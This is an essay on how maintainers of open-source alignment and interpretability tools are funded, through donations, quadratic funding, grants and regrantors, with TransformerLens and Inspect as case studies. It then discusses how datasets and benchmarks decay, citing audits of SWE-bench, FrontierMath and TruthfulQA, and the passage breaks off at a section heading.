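By July 2026 GitHub Sponsors had passed $100 million in donations and supported more than 70,000 maintainers and organisations, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. That is a mean of about $1,400 per recipient over seven years. Donors gave the most recent $10 million in five months, a rate of $24 million a year, which would pay 200 people a salary of $120,000. The Pledge's 37 members have paid $8.4 million in about two years, enough to pay 35 people the same salary over that period.

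*Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* argues that every attempt to get users to pay out of goodwill has failed at scale. This is slightly overstated, since one such programme is worth $24 million a year, but that money has to cover all of open source.

In 2022, organisations provided nearly 40% of the money on GitHub Sponsors, and their average sponsorship was worth almost 15 times an individual's. Together these figures imply that organisations made only about 4% of sponsorships. GitHub reports that their share of the money has grown since.

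The mean doesn't show how unevenly donations are distributed, and GitHub doesn't publish what each recipient earns. For *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships*, Hiltz and Ghaleb (2026) built a program that continuously collects the public records. Their first sample comes from a single 72-hour run, so it can't yet show how sponsorships change over time. It contains 8,599 accounts with sponsors, far fewer than the 70,000 GitHub reports. Public profiles stop counting a one-time gift once the payment is complete, which may explain part of the difference. GitHub doesn't state how it arrived at 70,000, but the figure may also include people who have since lost their sponsors. The sample should be treated with some caution because the paper gives 49,148 as both its total size and the number of accounts open to sponsorship.

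Older data from other platforms do include amounts. *How to Not Get Rich* (Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) examined 817 JavaScript projects that asked for donations through Patreon or Open Collective. Over nine months in 2018 and 2019, the projects received a mean of $6,108 and a median of $55. Thirty percent received nothing, and 5% received more than $1,000 a month. The most successful project raised $589,382, about an eighth of the total. Some projects share a donation page, so these figures may count the same gift twice.

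Many people who ask for money on GitHub Sponsors also get none. Estimates of the share who have ever had a sponsor range from 14% in *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) to 39% in *GitHub Sponsors* (Shimada, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). *GitHub Sponsors* looked only at contributors to projects with at least ten stars, which probably explains much of the gap. Conti and colleagues found that 32% had had a sponsor by June 2022.

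### Does the money change the work?

There is better evidence that popular projects attract more money than that funding leads to more work. Overney and colleagues found that, among the JavaScript projects that received any money, the amount rose with a project's stars and downloads, but the number of other packages that depended on it made no clear difference. Developers surveyed for *Who, What, Why and How?* thought that useful and active work attracted sponsors, but the strongest predictor was the developer's social standing on GitHub.

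This is bad for software that people rely on without noticing. Tsakpinis and colleagues found that only a third of the 730 Python packages with the highest modelled impact had a donation link, although 97% listed a way to contact somebody. A funder who wants to support an obscure dependency may have to write to its maintainer first.

Overney and colleagues followed about 340 projects for nine months before and nine months after their first donation. The number of commits had been rising slowly, did not jump when the money arrived, and stopped rising afterwards. Issues closed after the first donation had been open for about 30% less time than those closed before it, but the underlying trend did not improve. Only 16 of the projects received more than $1,000 in the nine months, so this is mostly a test of very small donations.

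Among 540 projects on Open Collective, 64% had spent less than a quarter of the money they received. Some may have been saving for a larger expense, and some maintainers may have felt uncomfortable paying themselves.

Conti and colleagues studied the effect of being able to receive sponsorship separately from the effect of receiving it. They first compared developers who signed up for GitHub Sponsors with a random group who did not, giving more weight to people who had been similarly active before the programme. The two groups had followed similar trends until the launch, but afterwards those who signed up created 54% more new repositories each month than would be expected from the comparison group. However, people signed up at different times over three years, and a developer whose project became successful in 2020 had more reason to join, so success may have led to signing up as well as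 the reverse.

They then compared developers who received a first sponsorship with others who had signed up but never received one. After the first sponsorship, developers created 16% fewer new repositories and opened fewer issues, but their number of commits did not change. The researchers suspect that payment weakened people's enjoyment of unpaid work, an effect economists call crowding out. The decline was no worse after GitHub's matching money ran out, which counts against the idea that developers were disappointed by small sums.

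This result is less discouraging for a funder of maintenance, because a developer who starts fewer projects but makes as many commits may be looking after the old ones. Medappa, Tunc and Li (2023) found some support for this in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*. In their data, sponsorship increased reviews of pull requests and did not change the number of new pull requests, while sponsored developers asked and answered fewer questions on the help site Stack Overflow. The versions of both papers cited here had not been peer reviewed.

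Small donations therefore seem to depend on popularity and to lead to little extra coding, though they may shift some effort towards maintenance. Very few people in these samples received enough to leave a job, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a full salary.

### What a small library could expect

Suppose the maintainer of a library needs a salary of $120,000. At the Pledge's rate of $2,000 a year per developer, employers of 60 developers could cover it by giving the library their whole pledge. But those developers also rely on hundreds of other packages. If their employers split the money evenly among 300 packages, the library would receive $6.67 a year per developer, and covering the salary would require pledges for 18,000 developers.

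Companies don't have to split their pledges evenly among projects. The software company Sanity pledged $146,000 for 2025, equivalent to $2,000 for each of 73 developers, and named 18 recipients. It gave $60,000 of that to a single project, Tailwind CSS (Hillestad and Melvær, 2026, *Open Source Pledge 2025*). A company that picks recipients by hand may give one tool a useful sum, while automatic distribution usually gives small amounts to many tools. When GitHub divided $500,000 among more than 900 maintainers whose code it used, each received about $550 on average (*Thank you to our maintainers*).

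An interpretability library with 300 research users would find either route difficult:

- The salary comes to $400 a year per user, which few doctoral students would pay. If 5% of users gave $10 a month, the library would raise $1,800 a year, or about four days of the maintainer's pay.
- If 60 of the users were developers at companies in the Pledge, and each company gave the library 5% of what it pledged for them, the total would be $6,000, or about two and a half weeks' pay.
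- A scan of dependencies may miss the library altogether if researchers use it in notebooks that their employers never connect to thanks.dev.

One large laboratory could change this. If it employed 1,000 developers and joined the Pledge, it would owe $2 million a year, and 6% of that would cover the salary. The maintainer would probably do better to spend a week persuading one laboratory than promoting a donation page, though she would then depend on that laboratory. But a donation page takes little time to set up, and the donations can pay for test servers. Shimada and colleagues found that having a donor in a developer's community was linked to receiving sponsorship, so a public gift from a well-known researcher might encourage others.

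### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses a large donor's money to top up small gifts, and gives most to projects that many people support. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. If c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts to a project, the project receives:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The matching fund pays the difference between this total and the gifts themselves. The same $100 can therefore produce very different results.

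| Gifts | Project receives | Matching fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 of $25 | $400 | $300 |
| 10 of $10 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 100 of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The formula is meant to correct free riding. When a donor gives one more dollar, the total rises by the sum of the square roots of all the gifts divided by the square root of her own gift, which is about $10 if there are ten equal gifts. She will therefore keep giving as long as another dollar of maintenance is worth at least 10 cents to her. When all ten donors stop at that point, the last dollar of maintenance is worth ten times 10 cents to the group, which equals what it costs and so meets the Samuelson condition for the efficient amount.

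The result depends on donors knowing what the tool is worth to them and deciding independently, and on an unlimited matching fund. Real funds are limited, so organisers usually shrink all the matches in proportion. Suppose a fund has $5,000, and one tool receives $10 from each of 10 users while another receives $10 from each of 40. The formula calls for matches of $900 and $15,600, which shrink to about $273 and $4,727. The second tool has four times as many donors but gets about 17 times as much matching money. An alignment library would do badly in a round against popular web software, so a funder would need to hold a separate round for alignment tools.

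Cheating is also profitable. Splitting a $100 donation among ten fake accounts raises the total a tool receives from $100 to $1,000. Identity checks can stop that, but they don't stop real people from working together. If a laboratory gave 50 employees $10 each to donate to its own tool, it would spend $500 and the tool would receive $25,000, provided the fund could pay in full.

The platform Gitcoin has held funding rounds for open-source software since 2019, mostly for projects connected with the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and has faced both problems. It added identity checks and later began to reduce the match when the same group of donors supports the same projects. Its rounds show that the method can distribute real money to many projects, but that organisers must keep looking for abuse. Projects that campaign well attract more donors, so the winners were not necessarily the projects most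 in need of maintenance.

Alignment research has an advantage here, because a funder could check a list of a few hundred researchers by hand. However, many of them work for a handful of organisations. A rule that discounts colleagues who have agreed to support a tool would also discount colleagues who sincerely like it, because the two groups would look much the same. A simpler option is to give every researcher on the list the same number of votes and treat the results as advice. This shows what users value without letting anyone multiply money.

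### Selling products and support

A project can also keep its code free and sell something else, such as support, training, a hosted version or extra features. Only buyers get these, so users who want them can't wait for others to pay. But the income depends on demand for what the project sells, which can fall even as use of the free code grows.

Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, is a recent example. Its company, Tailwind Labs, sold ready-made designs to developers who mostly found them through the free documentation. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, announced that the company had laid off 75% of its engineering team. Hillestad and Melvær report that more than 617,000 websites used the software and developers downloaded it 75 million times a month. Yet revenue had fallen by 80%, and visits to the documentation had fallen by 40% since early 2023. Wathan blamed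 AI tools, which write Tailwind code for developers so they don't need to visit the site.

The lost visits explain only part of the fall in revenue. If sales had dropped in line with visits, revenue would have fallen by 40%. It fell by 80%, so each visit must also have brought in about two-thirds less money. AI tools could also explain that, since they can write designs that people used to buy. A shortage of new customers could explain it too, because people buy the product only once. Sanity responded by doubling its support from $30,000 to $60,000, which is half of one $120,000 salary.

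Alignment tools face the same risk, because their users rely heavily on coding assistants. A maintainer who sells tutorials or answers to routine questions would be competing with those assistants. It would be safer to sell work that needs her judgement or her authority over the project, such as checking a lab's results, adapting the tool to an unreleased model, or promising to fix serious bugs within two days.

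Support contracts also take time away from the shared tool. Suppose ten laboratories each pay $12,000 a year, which covers the maintainer's $120,000 salary. If each needs three hours of help a week, she spends 30 hours on customers and has perhaps 10 left for everyone else. The contracts should therefore limit each customer's hours and reserve part of the fee for general maintenance. They should also let her publish any fix that other users need, because otherwise she might be paid to repair ten private copies while the public version falls behind.

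A subscription that covers many packages would spare maintainers most of the work of selling. Tidelift works this way and divides the revenue according to which packages its customers use. A library that only a few laboratories need would earn little from such a scheme, unless those laboratories set up their own subscription for the tools they share.

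## Raising money from grant-makers, governments and endowments

Foundations and governments can pay a maintainer's whole salary, which few groups of users will do. But they usually pay for a fixed period and a stated purpose, more often new work than upkeep. A maintainer who applies needs to know how long the money lasts and what comparable projects did when theirs ran out.

### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

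The Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative in April 2014, within weeks of the discovery of Heartbleed. About a dozen technology companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. Some of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code.

James Walden analysed OpenSSL's records in a 2020 study and found large improvements by the end of 2016. Developers were making three times as many changes a month, the code had become less complex, and they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Money and worldwide attention reached the project at the same time, so the study can't show how much either would have done alone.

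The crisis money was temporary, and the initiative ended in 2020, when OpenSSF took over its work. But OpenSSL could also sell support. Its top contract cost $50,000 a year, so three customers could pay one $150,000 salary. An interpretability library could not count on a similar rescue, because a serious fault in one might invalidate several papers but would not expose anyone's credit card details. Few companies would need a support contract for one, either.

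### Programmes that take applications

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, started its Essential Open Source Software for Science programme in 2019. The first round gave $5 million to tools that biomedical researchers use, and applicants could apply for money for maintenance as well as new features. The initiative's staff reviewed the first five rounds in 2024, but the review covered only recipients, so it can't show how they would have done without the grants. The initiative has since concentrated on its own biology institutes, so projects can't plan on another round.

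The US National Science Foundation's Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems programme pays for building an organisation around an open-source project, but its rules exclude developing the software itself. A first award of up to $300,000 covers a year of planning. A later one of up to $1.5 million covers two years of setting up governance, recruiting contributors and improving security practices. An alignment tool's maintainers could use such an award to plan a move to a nonprofit, but they would need other funding to pay the person who reviews pull requests.

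Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, comes closest to treating code as public infrastructure. It put more than €23 million into 60 projects in its first two years, an average of about €380,000 each. It hires maintainers to do agreed tasks and pays as they finish them, and in 2025 it added a fellowship for individual maintainers. It looks for software that many other programs need, so it is more likely to support a package that Inspect depends on than Inspect itself. Its budget depends on a yearly vote in the German parliament.

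| Source | Usual length | What it pays for | When the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | Three years | Developers and audits for critical security software | OpenSSL had support contracts |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | One or two years | Maintaining and developing biomedical software | Projects look for another funder |
| National Science Foundation | One or two years | Building an organisation around a project | The new organisation has to raise its own money |
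| Sovereign Tech Agency | Until the agreed tasks are done | Specific work on widely needed software | Maintainers negotiate a new contract or return to other income |
| Open Source Endowment | No fixed end | Grants from investment returns | The capital remains for later grants |

### What grants did for Astropy

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, is the closest scientific comparison for a tool like TransformerLens. Researchers started it in 2011 for their own work. It has little commercial use, and most of its contributors have other jobs. In 2016, Demitri Muna and colleagues complained in a paper, *The Astropy Problem*, that most astronomers used the library but almost nobody paid for it, and that contributors got little professional credit.

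In 2019 the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation awarded the project $900,000 over three years, and NASA later also gave it a grant. The foundation's money came to $300,000 a year, enough for two full-time salaries before any sponsor's fee was deducted. The project previously had no funding, and the foundation's money let it pay for dull tasks that volunteers had put off.

But the project's 2022 paper still ends with the challenges it faced. A grant can't easily pay for the time of an astronomer who already has a full-time post, because her university would have to release her from other duties. A younger contributor can take the money, but she still gets little academic credit for maintenance. Somebody also has to write the proposals, choose whom to pay and report to the funder, and the people who understand the project well enough to do this are usually its busiest maintainers. An alignment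 library that won a similar grant would face the same problems, except that more of its contributors work independently and could start at once.

### Why security is easier to fund

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to make widely used open-source software more secure. In IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech*, Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman says that maintainers now get many reports of real bugs from AI tools. He thinks the core Linux team can cope, but that the 500 most used projects, which typically have one to five developers, need help sorting reports and preparing fixes.

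If the foundation divided the money equally among 500 projects, each would get $25,000, or two months of a $150,000 annual salary. The money would do more good if it went to fewer projects, or to shared tools that all 500 could use. Kroah-Hartman suggests a bug-fixing tool that developers could run on their own machines.

The donors have obvious reasons to choose security. Android is built on Linux, OpenAI runs its large models with Kubernetes, and an attack on either could hurt the companies directly. Security work also produces numbers for a progress report, though they are easy to misread. The Linux kernel's developers published 5,803 vulnerabilities in 2025, 31% more than the year before, but attackers are known to have used only one of them. The 91 vulnerabilities found in OpenSSL after Heartbleed were a sign that people had finally started looking for them.

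A maintainer could apply to security funders for the security part of her work, such as repairing a sandbox or making releases harder to tamper with. She will need another source of money for work like supporting a new model in an interpretability library, which doesn't prevent attacks or protect a donor's product.

### TransformerLens, grant by grant

Joseph Bloom was one of two maintainers of TransformerLens before Bryce Meyer took over in April 2024. In February 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants mostly for AI safety, gave Bloom $50,000 for six months of research, according to its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). He raised another $51,400 on Manifund, also for research. His progress report to the Manifund donors described experiments on a model that navigates a grid and on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into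 parts that people can interpret, but it listed no work on TransformerLens. His funders had paid for findings, so hours spent on other people's pull requests would have slowed the work they were judging.

In August 2023, eight months before Meyer took charge of TransformerLens, the fund gave him $50,000 to build and improve open-source interpretability tools. The fund's list, published by Linch Zhang, doesn't include the length of this stipend or any other award under Meyer's name up to April 2024. He may have received another, since Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that 25 recipients are listed anonymously and another 13 are not listed at all.

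| Period | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $101,400 to Bloom, for research | Bloom helps to maintain the library alongside his research |
| August 2023 | $50,000 to Meyer, for interpretability tools | Meyer does not yet run TransformerLens |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | **Possible gap:** no public award to Meyer in the fund's list for April 2024, and later income unclear | Meyer takes over part-time and releases version 2.0 |
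| July and August 2025 | About $18,000 from three regrantors | Two months' work towards version 3.0 |
| Rest of 2025 | Full-time pay from an unnamed source | First test releases of version 3.0 |
| From January 2026 | **Gap:** no announced funding | Meyer steps back, Larson takes over in February and releases version 3.0 in April |

In his first month as maintainer, Meyer dealt with every open pull request, many of which had waited a long time. He merged about 30 of them, from around 20 people. He hoped to work on the library full time for at least a year.

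In 2025, Meyer asked for much less on Manifund. He requested $10,000 to pay himself for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal was $30,000, which would have kept him working on the library for the rest of the year. The money would go first to the new way of loading models, then to general support. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months and disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his own projects would benefit. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists about $13,000 from Nanda, $3,000 from Ryan Kidd and $2,000 from Austin Chen, together 60% of the goal.

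One supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, wrote under the request that over 500 public repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. If the count is right, it shows wide use. But some are probably finished coursework, or code for papers that nobody will run again. A funder would learn more from how many had changed in the past six months and how many had owners who were waiting for a new model.

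Meyer expected the first test release of version 3.0 to take two months' work. He published one and reported that it covered about 90% of the old version's uses. He also wrote that he had full-time funding until the end of the year, presumably 2025. Larson had to complete the final version, which came out on 17 April 2026, about nine months after the first regrant. Meyer had already listed a wrapper of this kind among his ideas in spring 2024, when he hoped to solve the problem within a year.

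Larson wrote that Meyer needed to step back but didn't say why. The timing suggests that the end of the money may have been the reason, since the pay Meyer had announced ran out in December and he had a successor by February. Larson planned to spend the month after the release fixing bugs and clearing the remaining pull requests, and he mentioned no grant for that work in his announcement. He is also building a tool that uses Claude to draft the adapter for each new kind of model, which could reduce the labour that future grants need to cover.

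### Living on short grants

Anthony Duong, an engineer who contributes to Inspect, had a similar year. Marius Hobbhahn gave him $10,000 in August 2025 and another $10,000 in September, which he described as a bridge until other funding came through. The other funding didn't come. Duong worked for seven months, the last five unpaid, and wrote 56 pull requests that maintainers accepted into Inspect and related projects. The $20,000 averages less than $3,000 for each month he worked, compared with the roughly $15,000 a month he had estimated he could earn in industry.

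Bridge funding is meant to cover a gap between two periods of secure funding, but in both of these cases it was closer to the main source of income. It also makes an unstable arrangement look efficient, because a funder who sees seven months of work done for two months' pay may conclude that the project needs no more money.

Even a fully paid stipend is worth less than a salary of the same amount. Bergal and colleagues explain that the Long-Term Future Fund often offered about 70% of what someone would earn in industry, without health insurance or an office. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought that self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover such costs. At 70%, someone who could earn $180,000 in industry would get $126,000. If she had to cover those costs from the stipend, it would be worth as much to her as a salary of $90,000 to $105,000, and she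 would have no job when it ended.

Each grant renewal is another chance to lose a maintainer. Suppose each renewal has an 80% chance of success. To stay for three years on six-month grants, she needs five renewals and has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting them all. With one-year grants, she needs two and has a 64% chance. A sensible person in this position keeps looking for other work and puts off a rewrite that would take longer than her current grant.

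The 80% may have nothing to do with her performance. When the fund had less money at the end of 2022, it raised its standard enough that it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It kept raising the standard until about September 2023, when it was short of cash, and later lowered it. The fund also became stricter about interpretability because other funders had entered the area. A library could lose its funding in such a period even if its users were just as satisfied as before.

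The fund also took a median of 29 days to respond to applications in 2022 and early 2023, so a maintainer with a two-month grant would have had to reapply halfway through to have an even chance of an answer before her money ran out.

### Why regrantors are fast and why they stop

Manifund gives each regrantor a budget of $100,000 or more. Regrantors are usually researchers, so they often already know the applicant or the tool. They can also decide without a committee, so Manifund can pay within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't applied, as Nanda did with Meyer.

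The same features limit how much regrantors can do. One maintainer's $150,000 salary would use up most or all of a regrantor's budget, and typical grants are between $5,000 and $50,000. Between April 2025 and June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants totaling $2.0 million, or about $14,000 each. At least $95,000 of this went to shared tools, compared with $100,000 for a feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI. The tool grants included $50,000 for Inspect Evals, $20,000 for Duong, $18,000 for TransformerLens, and $7,000 for SAELens (a library for sparse autoencoders) and related projects.

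Manifund thinks larger funders are better placed to pay for an organisation's yearly plans because they have much more money, even though they decide more slowly. It also wants its regrantors to find work that those funders have missed, which should no longer include a library that hundreds of people use. This division of labour is reasonable if a larger funder does take over.

Many large funders don't make grants as small as a maintainer needs. According to Manifund, Longview Philanthropy rarely considered grants below $200,000. A maintainer who needs $150,000 a year would fall below that limit, but would still need more than most regrantors would give. She may have a better chance if she asks for two years of funding at once, or applies jointly with the maintainer of another tool.

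The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to pay for projects of about this size, is closing. It has made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. Its head gives several reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, including that the managers had other work they thought more valuable and that some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals, were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

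A new Transformative AI Fund starts with about $1 million. EA Funds expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, which is a convenient size, but the fund is mainly for new projects. Maintainers of a library in its fourth year could qualify most easily by proposing a new feature, which would later need upkeep too. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors choose grants together, may suit such a library better. It expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. It accepts applications from individuals, so a maintainer can apply without a fiscal sponsor.

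### Arguments against permanent funding

The main objection to asking for permanent funding is that a tool can outlive its usefulness. If most researchers move to a better library, the old one's maintainer still has a reason to keep it going, and her permanent salary lets her do so. New users may choose it because it looks well supported. Meanwhile, the developers of the better library work unpaid because funders believe they have already met the need for interpretability tools.

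Permanent funding also takes away an occasion to ask whether anyone needs the tool. Applying for grants is tiresome, but it makes a maintainer find out who her users are and explain what would happen without her. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund applied similar reasoning to themselves. They wanted donors to judge the new team on its own record, so they didn't pass the fund's name to it.

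An endowment invests its capital and spends only part of the returns, often about 5% of the capital a year. At that rate, a tool would need a $3 million endowment to pay one $150,000 salary. The same $3 million could pay that salary directly for 20 years. Few people would expect today's interpretability libraries to still matter by then, so endowing a single one makes little sense.

A shared endowment can move its money to whatever tools matter at the time. The Open Source Endowment does this for open source in general, but pledges at its launch in early 2026 came to less than $1 million. An annual payout of 5% on a full $1 million would pay one maintainer for four months of each year. The Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) reports that the endowment's executive director, Jonathan Starr, led a conference discussion called "Is Open Source Dying?", so the fund is also trying to attract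 attention to the problem. A shared endowment still needs people to choose which projects to fund, and they too can become attached to old favourites.

Renewable grants of several years offer most of the security without the permanence. For a tool with one full-time maintainer, a funder could use these terms:

- The grant lasts three years and pays for maintenance by name, including reviews, bug fixes and support for new models. At $150,000 a year it costs $450,000, or $500,000 if a fiscal sponsor keeps 10%.
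- At the end of the second year the funder reviews how the tool is used. It asks which research groups would have to stop without it, whether they have a good alternative, and whether the maintainer answers them. Somebody who neither wrote the tool nor depends on it should do the review.
- If the tool passes, the funder adds three years from the end of the current grant. The maintainer then always knows at least a year ahead whether she has a job.
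- If it fails, the third year pays for an orderly end. She can help users move, hand the project to someone else, or leave a final version that still installs.

The review should compare a tool's use with that of its alternatives, because total downloads can keep growing out of habit. It should also allow for tools that only a few people use, but for important work. No funder has tested these exact terms on alignment tools, and committing to a bad maintainer for three years would be an expensive mistake. A funder could limit that risk by paying for one year first, which is still six times as long as the two months Meyer asked for.

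## Keeping datasets and benchmarks usable, and retiring them

A dataset can become useless even if its files never change, whereas a library that nobody updates will usually keep running if its users stay on old versions of its dependencies. A benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, is worth running only if its answers are right and the models under test haven't already seen them. Routine software tests won't detect when either condition fails.

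### How data decays

- Links break. When Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) looked for 38 datasets for *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, they couldn't find three of them, and two more survived only in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.
- Licences and consent change. People may learn years later that their photographs or messages are in a dataset, and object.
- Errors surface. Nobody may notice a wrong answer until a strong model keeps giving a different one.
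- Answers leak into training data. This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which makes its score misleading. A benchmark on a public website is always at risk of it.
- Models outgrow the test. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

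Correcting data also causes a problem that correcting code usually doesn't. When the owner of a benchmark corrects a question, all the earlier scores come from a slightly different test from the new ones. Users of TransformerLens, by contrast, only had to install the new version to benefit from the RoPE fix.

### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Peng and colleagues traced three datasets of images of people through 946 papers that cited them or datasets made from them. The creators of two of these, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them in April 2019, around the time researchers and journalists reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using them and that the people pictured had not consented. MS-Celeb-1M had about 10 million images of "celebrities", many of them fairly ordinary citizens. DukeMTMC's images came from cameras on Duke University's campus.

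In 2020, papers in the researchers' sample still used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times, and MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times. The sample was a fifth of the papers they had collected, so the full totals were probably about 365 and 270. All but one of the 73 DukeMTMC uses were of derivatives, which other people had made and could keep distributing.

The creators had given users little guidance. DukeMTMC's website disappeared, and one of its creators apologised, but not through official channels. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the research challenge was over, which gave nobody else a reason to stop using the data. Taking down the websites also removed the licences. People had also copied the data without its terms. Of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three repeated the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research.

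Derivatives are common. The third collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has at least 20, as Narayanan notes in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. Safety researchers reuse data in the same way. JailbreakBench tests whether users can trick models into helping with harmful requests, and some of its 100 requests come from two older benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. If AdvBench's owners corrected a request, the copy in JailbreakBench would stay uncorrected until somebody noticed.

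Peng and colleagues recommend dividing the responsibility. Dataset creators should state the permitted uses clearly, including whether the terms cover models trained on the data, and keep the terms online even after they withdraw the dataset. Conference committees should make authors name their datasets exactly and check that they haven't been retracted. Users should follow the terms and give readers a way to find the data. Other researchers should study how people use datasets without waiting for a scandal. Some creators objected that the field already undervalues making datasets, and that a duty to look after them would make the work even less attractive. Maintaining code has a similar problem with academic credit. Peng and colleagues mainly answer that conferences should reward dataset work more.

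Deprecation is the public announcement that a tool or dataset should no longer be used, with reasons and, where there is one, a replacement. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021), by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, proposes a standard report with six parts:

- the reasons for the decision, including the risks of continued use
- a plan for carrying it out and limiting the harm to people who rely on the data
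- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules on who may still have access afterwards, for example to study old models
- a check by conferences and journals on whether new papers use the dataset

Luccioni and colleagues also recommend giving each dataset a permanent identifier and keeping the reports in a central repository, so that a notice stays available even if the dataset's website goes offline. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had such an identifier.

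Neither group tested whether better notices reduce use. Peng and colleagues note that scientists keep citing retracted papers, partly because the retraction isn't visible everywhere the paper is. Conferences can enforce a check on authors, but not on a company that tests its models privately. A good notice would still have helped the authors who used DukeMTMC in 2020 without knowing its history.

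### What recent audits found

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a problem description and the project's code, and writes a fix that must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after software engineers screened 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers for each.

The screening missed many faults. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers each reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Another 26 had tests that covered extra features, and the other seven had various faults.

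The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a good model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, though the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

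OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Google's model could do so for one problem when given only its identification number. This proves that the models had been trained on some of the material, though it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. Better evidence of an effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning indicated that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

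OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, while coding agents supervised by a researcher counted 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these faults raised scores, because weak tests accepted incomplete fixes. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a pass rate of 80.3% must include at least 10 percentage points from broken ones.

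Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble, even with experts writing the questions. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across all four tiers, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

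One likely explanation for the gap between one in 20 and 42% is that a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, so human reviewers may have checked the argument without solving the problem themselves. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and small errors would be easy to miss. Scores rose across the board after the correction, but the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then the leader, reached 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest.

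All three audits came from organisations with a stake in the result. OpenAI's models compete on both coding benchmarks, so it benefits if their failures can be attributed to faulty tests. But the problems are public, so outsiders can check OpenAI's examples. Epoch AI was correcting its own work, which OpenAI had funded. Neither organisation's announcement gives the cost. The SWE-bench Verified audit used six reviewers for each of 138 problems, or 828 reviews. If each review took an hour, one engineer would need about 21 weeks to do them all, not counting time spent checking the findings.

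Smaller groups can also do this work. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), most of them at a university in Brussels, manually reviewed Omni-MATH, another mathematics benchmark. Their revised version has 4,181 problems with exact answers and a separate set of 247 non-standard problems.

TruthfulQA, a safety benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, has had a useful outside check. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer in its multiple-choice version almost 80% of the time without reading the question. The benchmark's authors responded with a new version that offers only two answers per question. Many safety questions are harder to audit than this because reviewers can't prove an answer wrong as they could in mathematics. Two careful reviewers may disagree, for example, about whether a model should explain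 how to pick a lock.

### When a dependency breaks a benchmark

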